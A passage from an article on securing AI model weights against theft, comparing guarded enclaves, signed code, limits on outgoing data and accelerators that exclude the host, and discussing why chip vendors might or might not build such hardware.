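The limit therefore protects a model well if a company uses it only for its own research, but much less well if it serves millions of people. A thief would normally have to hide the stolen data among genuine answers. Using 1% of the fastest connection, sending out the compressed copy would take nearly five months. Companies can tighten the limit by keeping a model's working notes inside the enclave and sending out only its final answers. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a company whose outputs are too large will need other controls.

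Signed code and network limits could be in place long before a new generation of chips. The buildings take longer, and Thiergart and colleagues list constructing them among the measures that companies must plan years ahead.

Guards and network limits work for an AI company that owns the weights and runs the building. They don't help the hospital much, because it sends its notes to someone else's data centre and has to trust the people who hire the guards and set the limits.

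### What excluding the host would add

Thiergart and colleagues require host-proof accelerators as well as the other measures, on the principle that each layer limits the damage when another fails.

| Measure | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded, shielded rooms | Intruders, interposers and radio leaks | A software attack on the host, or several insiders working together |
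| Signed code only | Programs that an attacker brings in | Flaws in approved programs |
| Limit on outgoing data | Bulk theft over the network | Small leaks and stolen drives |
| Accelerator that excludes the host | A compromised host reading the weights | Flaws in the accelerator or in approved operators |

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved driver and takes over a host inside the enclave. With today's accelerators, the attacker can read all the weights at once. The network limit slows theft over the network, but an insider could copy the weights to a drive and carry it out. If the accelerator kept the host from reading the weights, the attacker or insider would get only encrypted copies, which are useless without the key.

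The layers are not fully independent, since a state with a billion dollars could recruit a guard and buy an exploit, but it would have to succeed at both without being noticed. The accelerator's protection matters most for systems that cannot have a tight network limit and for models that run in other companies' buildings.

### Why vendors might build it, or not

That second case is also the main commercial argument. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a model owner could place an encrypted model with a cloud provider, in a small data centre near its users, or on a customer's own servers, without letting whoever runs the hardware copy it. AI companies could then sell to banks or governments that refuse to send data outside their buildings. An accelerator that did not need a CPU TEE would also work in a server with any maker's processor, and its owner would not have to replace it when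 researchers broke that processor's protections.

Laws may add some pressure. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that from 1 January 2027 Illinois will require large AI developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A company can probably meet such a general requirement with conventional security, so the law gives chip makers little reason to change their designs.

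Besides compatibility with existing software, NVIDIA has other reasons to keep the CPU involved in securing the GPU. Few of its customers are defending against a state with a billion dollars to spend. NVIDIA also now sells its own CPU, Vera, and customers would have one less reason to buy it with a GPU if the GPU were just as secure with any other processor.

Google and AWS design accelerators and also run the data centres that use them. Removing the need to trust the host would protect each company's customers from its administrators and from intruders, but not from the company itself, which would still design the chip and sign its firmware. Customers might therefore pay less for this feature than for the same feature from an independent chip maker.

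If the market does not provide such chips in time, governments could pay for them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, which would give companies the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. A large public order could persuade a chip maker to include features that most buyers would never turn on. Until then, the standard depends on AI companies writing the six requirements into their contracts, and a company that needs scarce accelerators quickly is in a weak position to insist on those terms.
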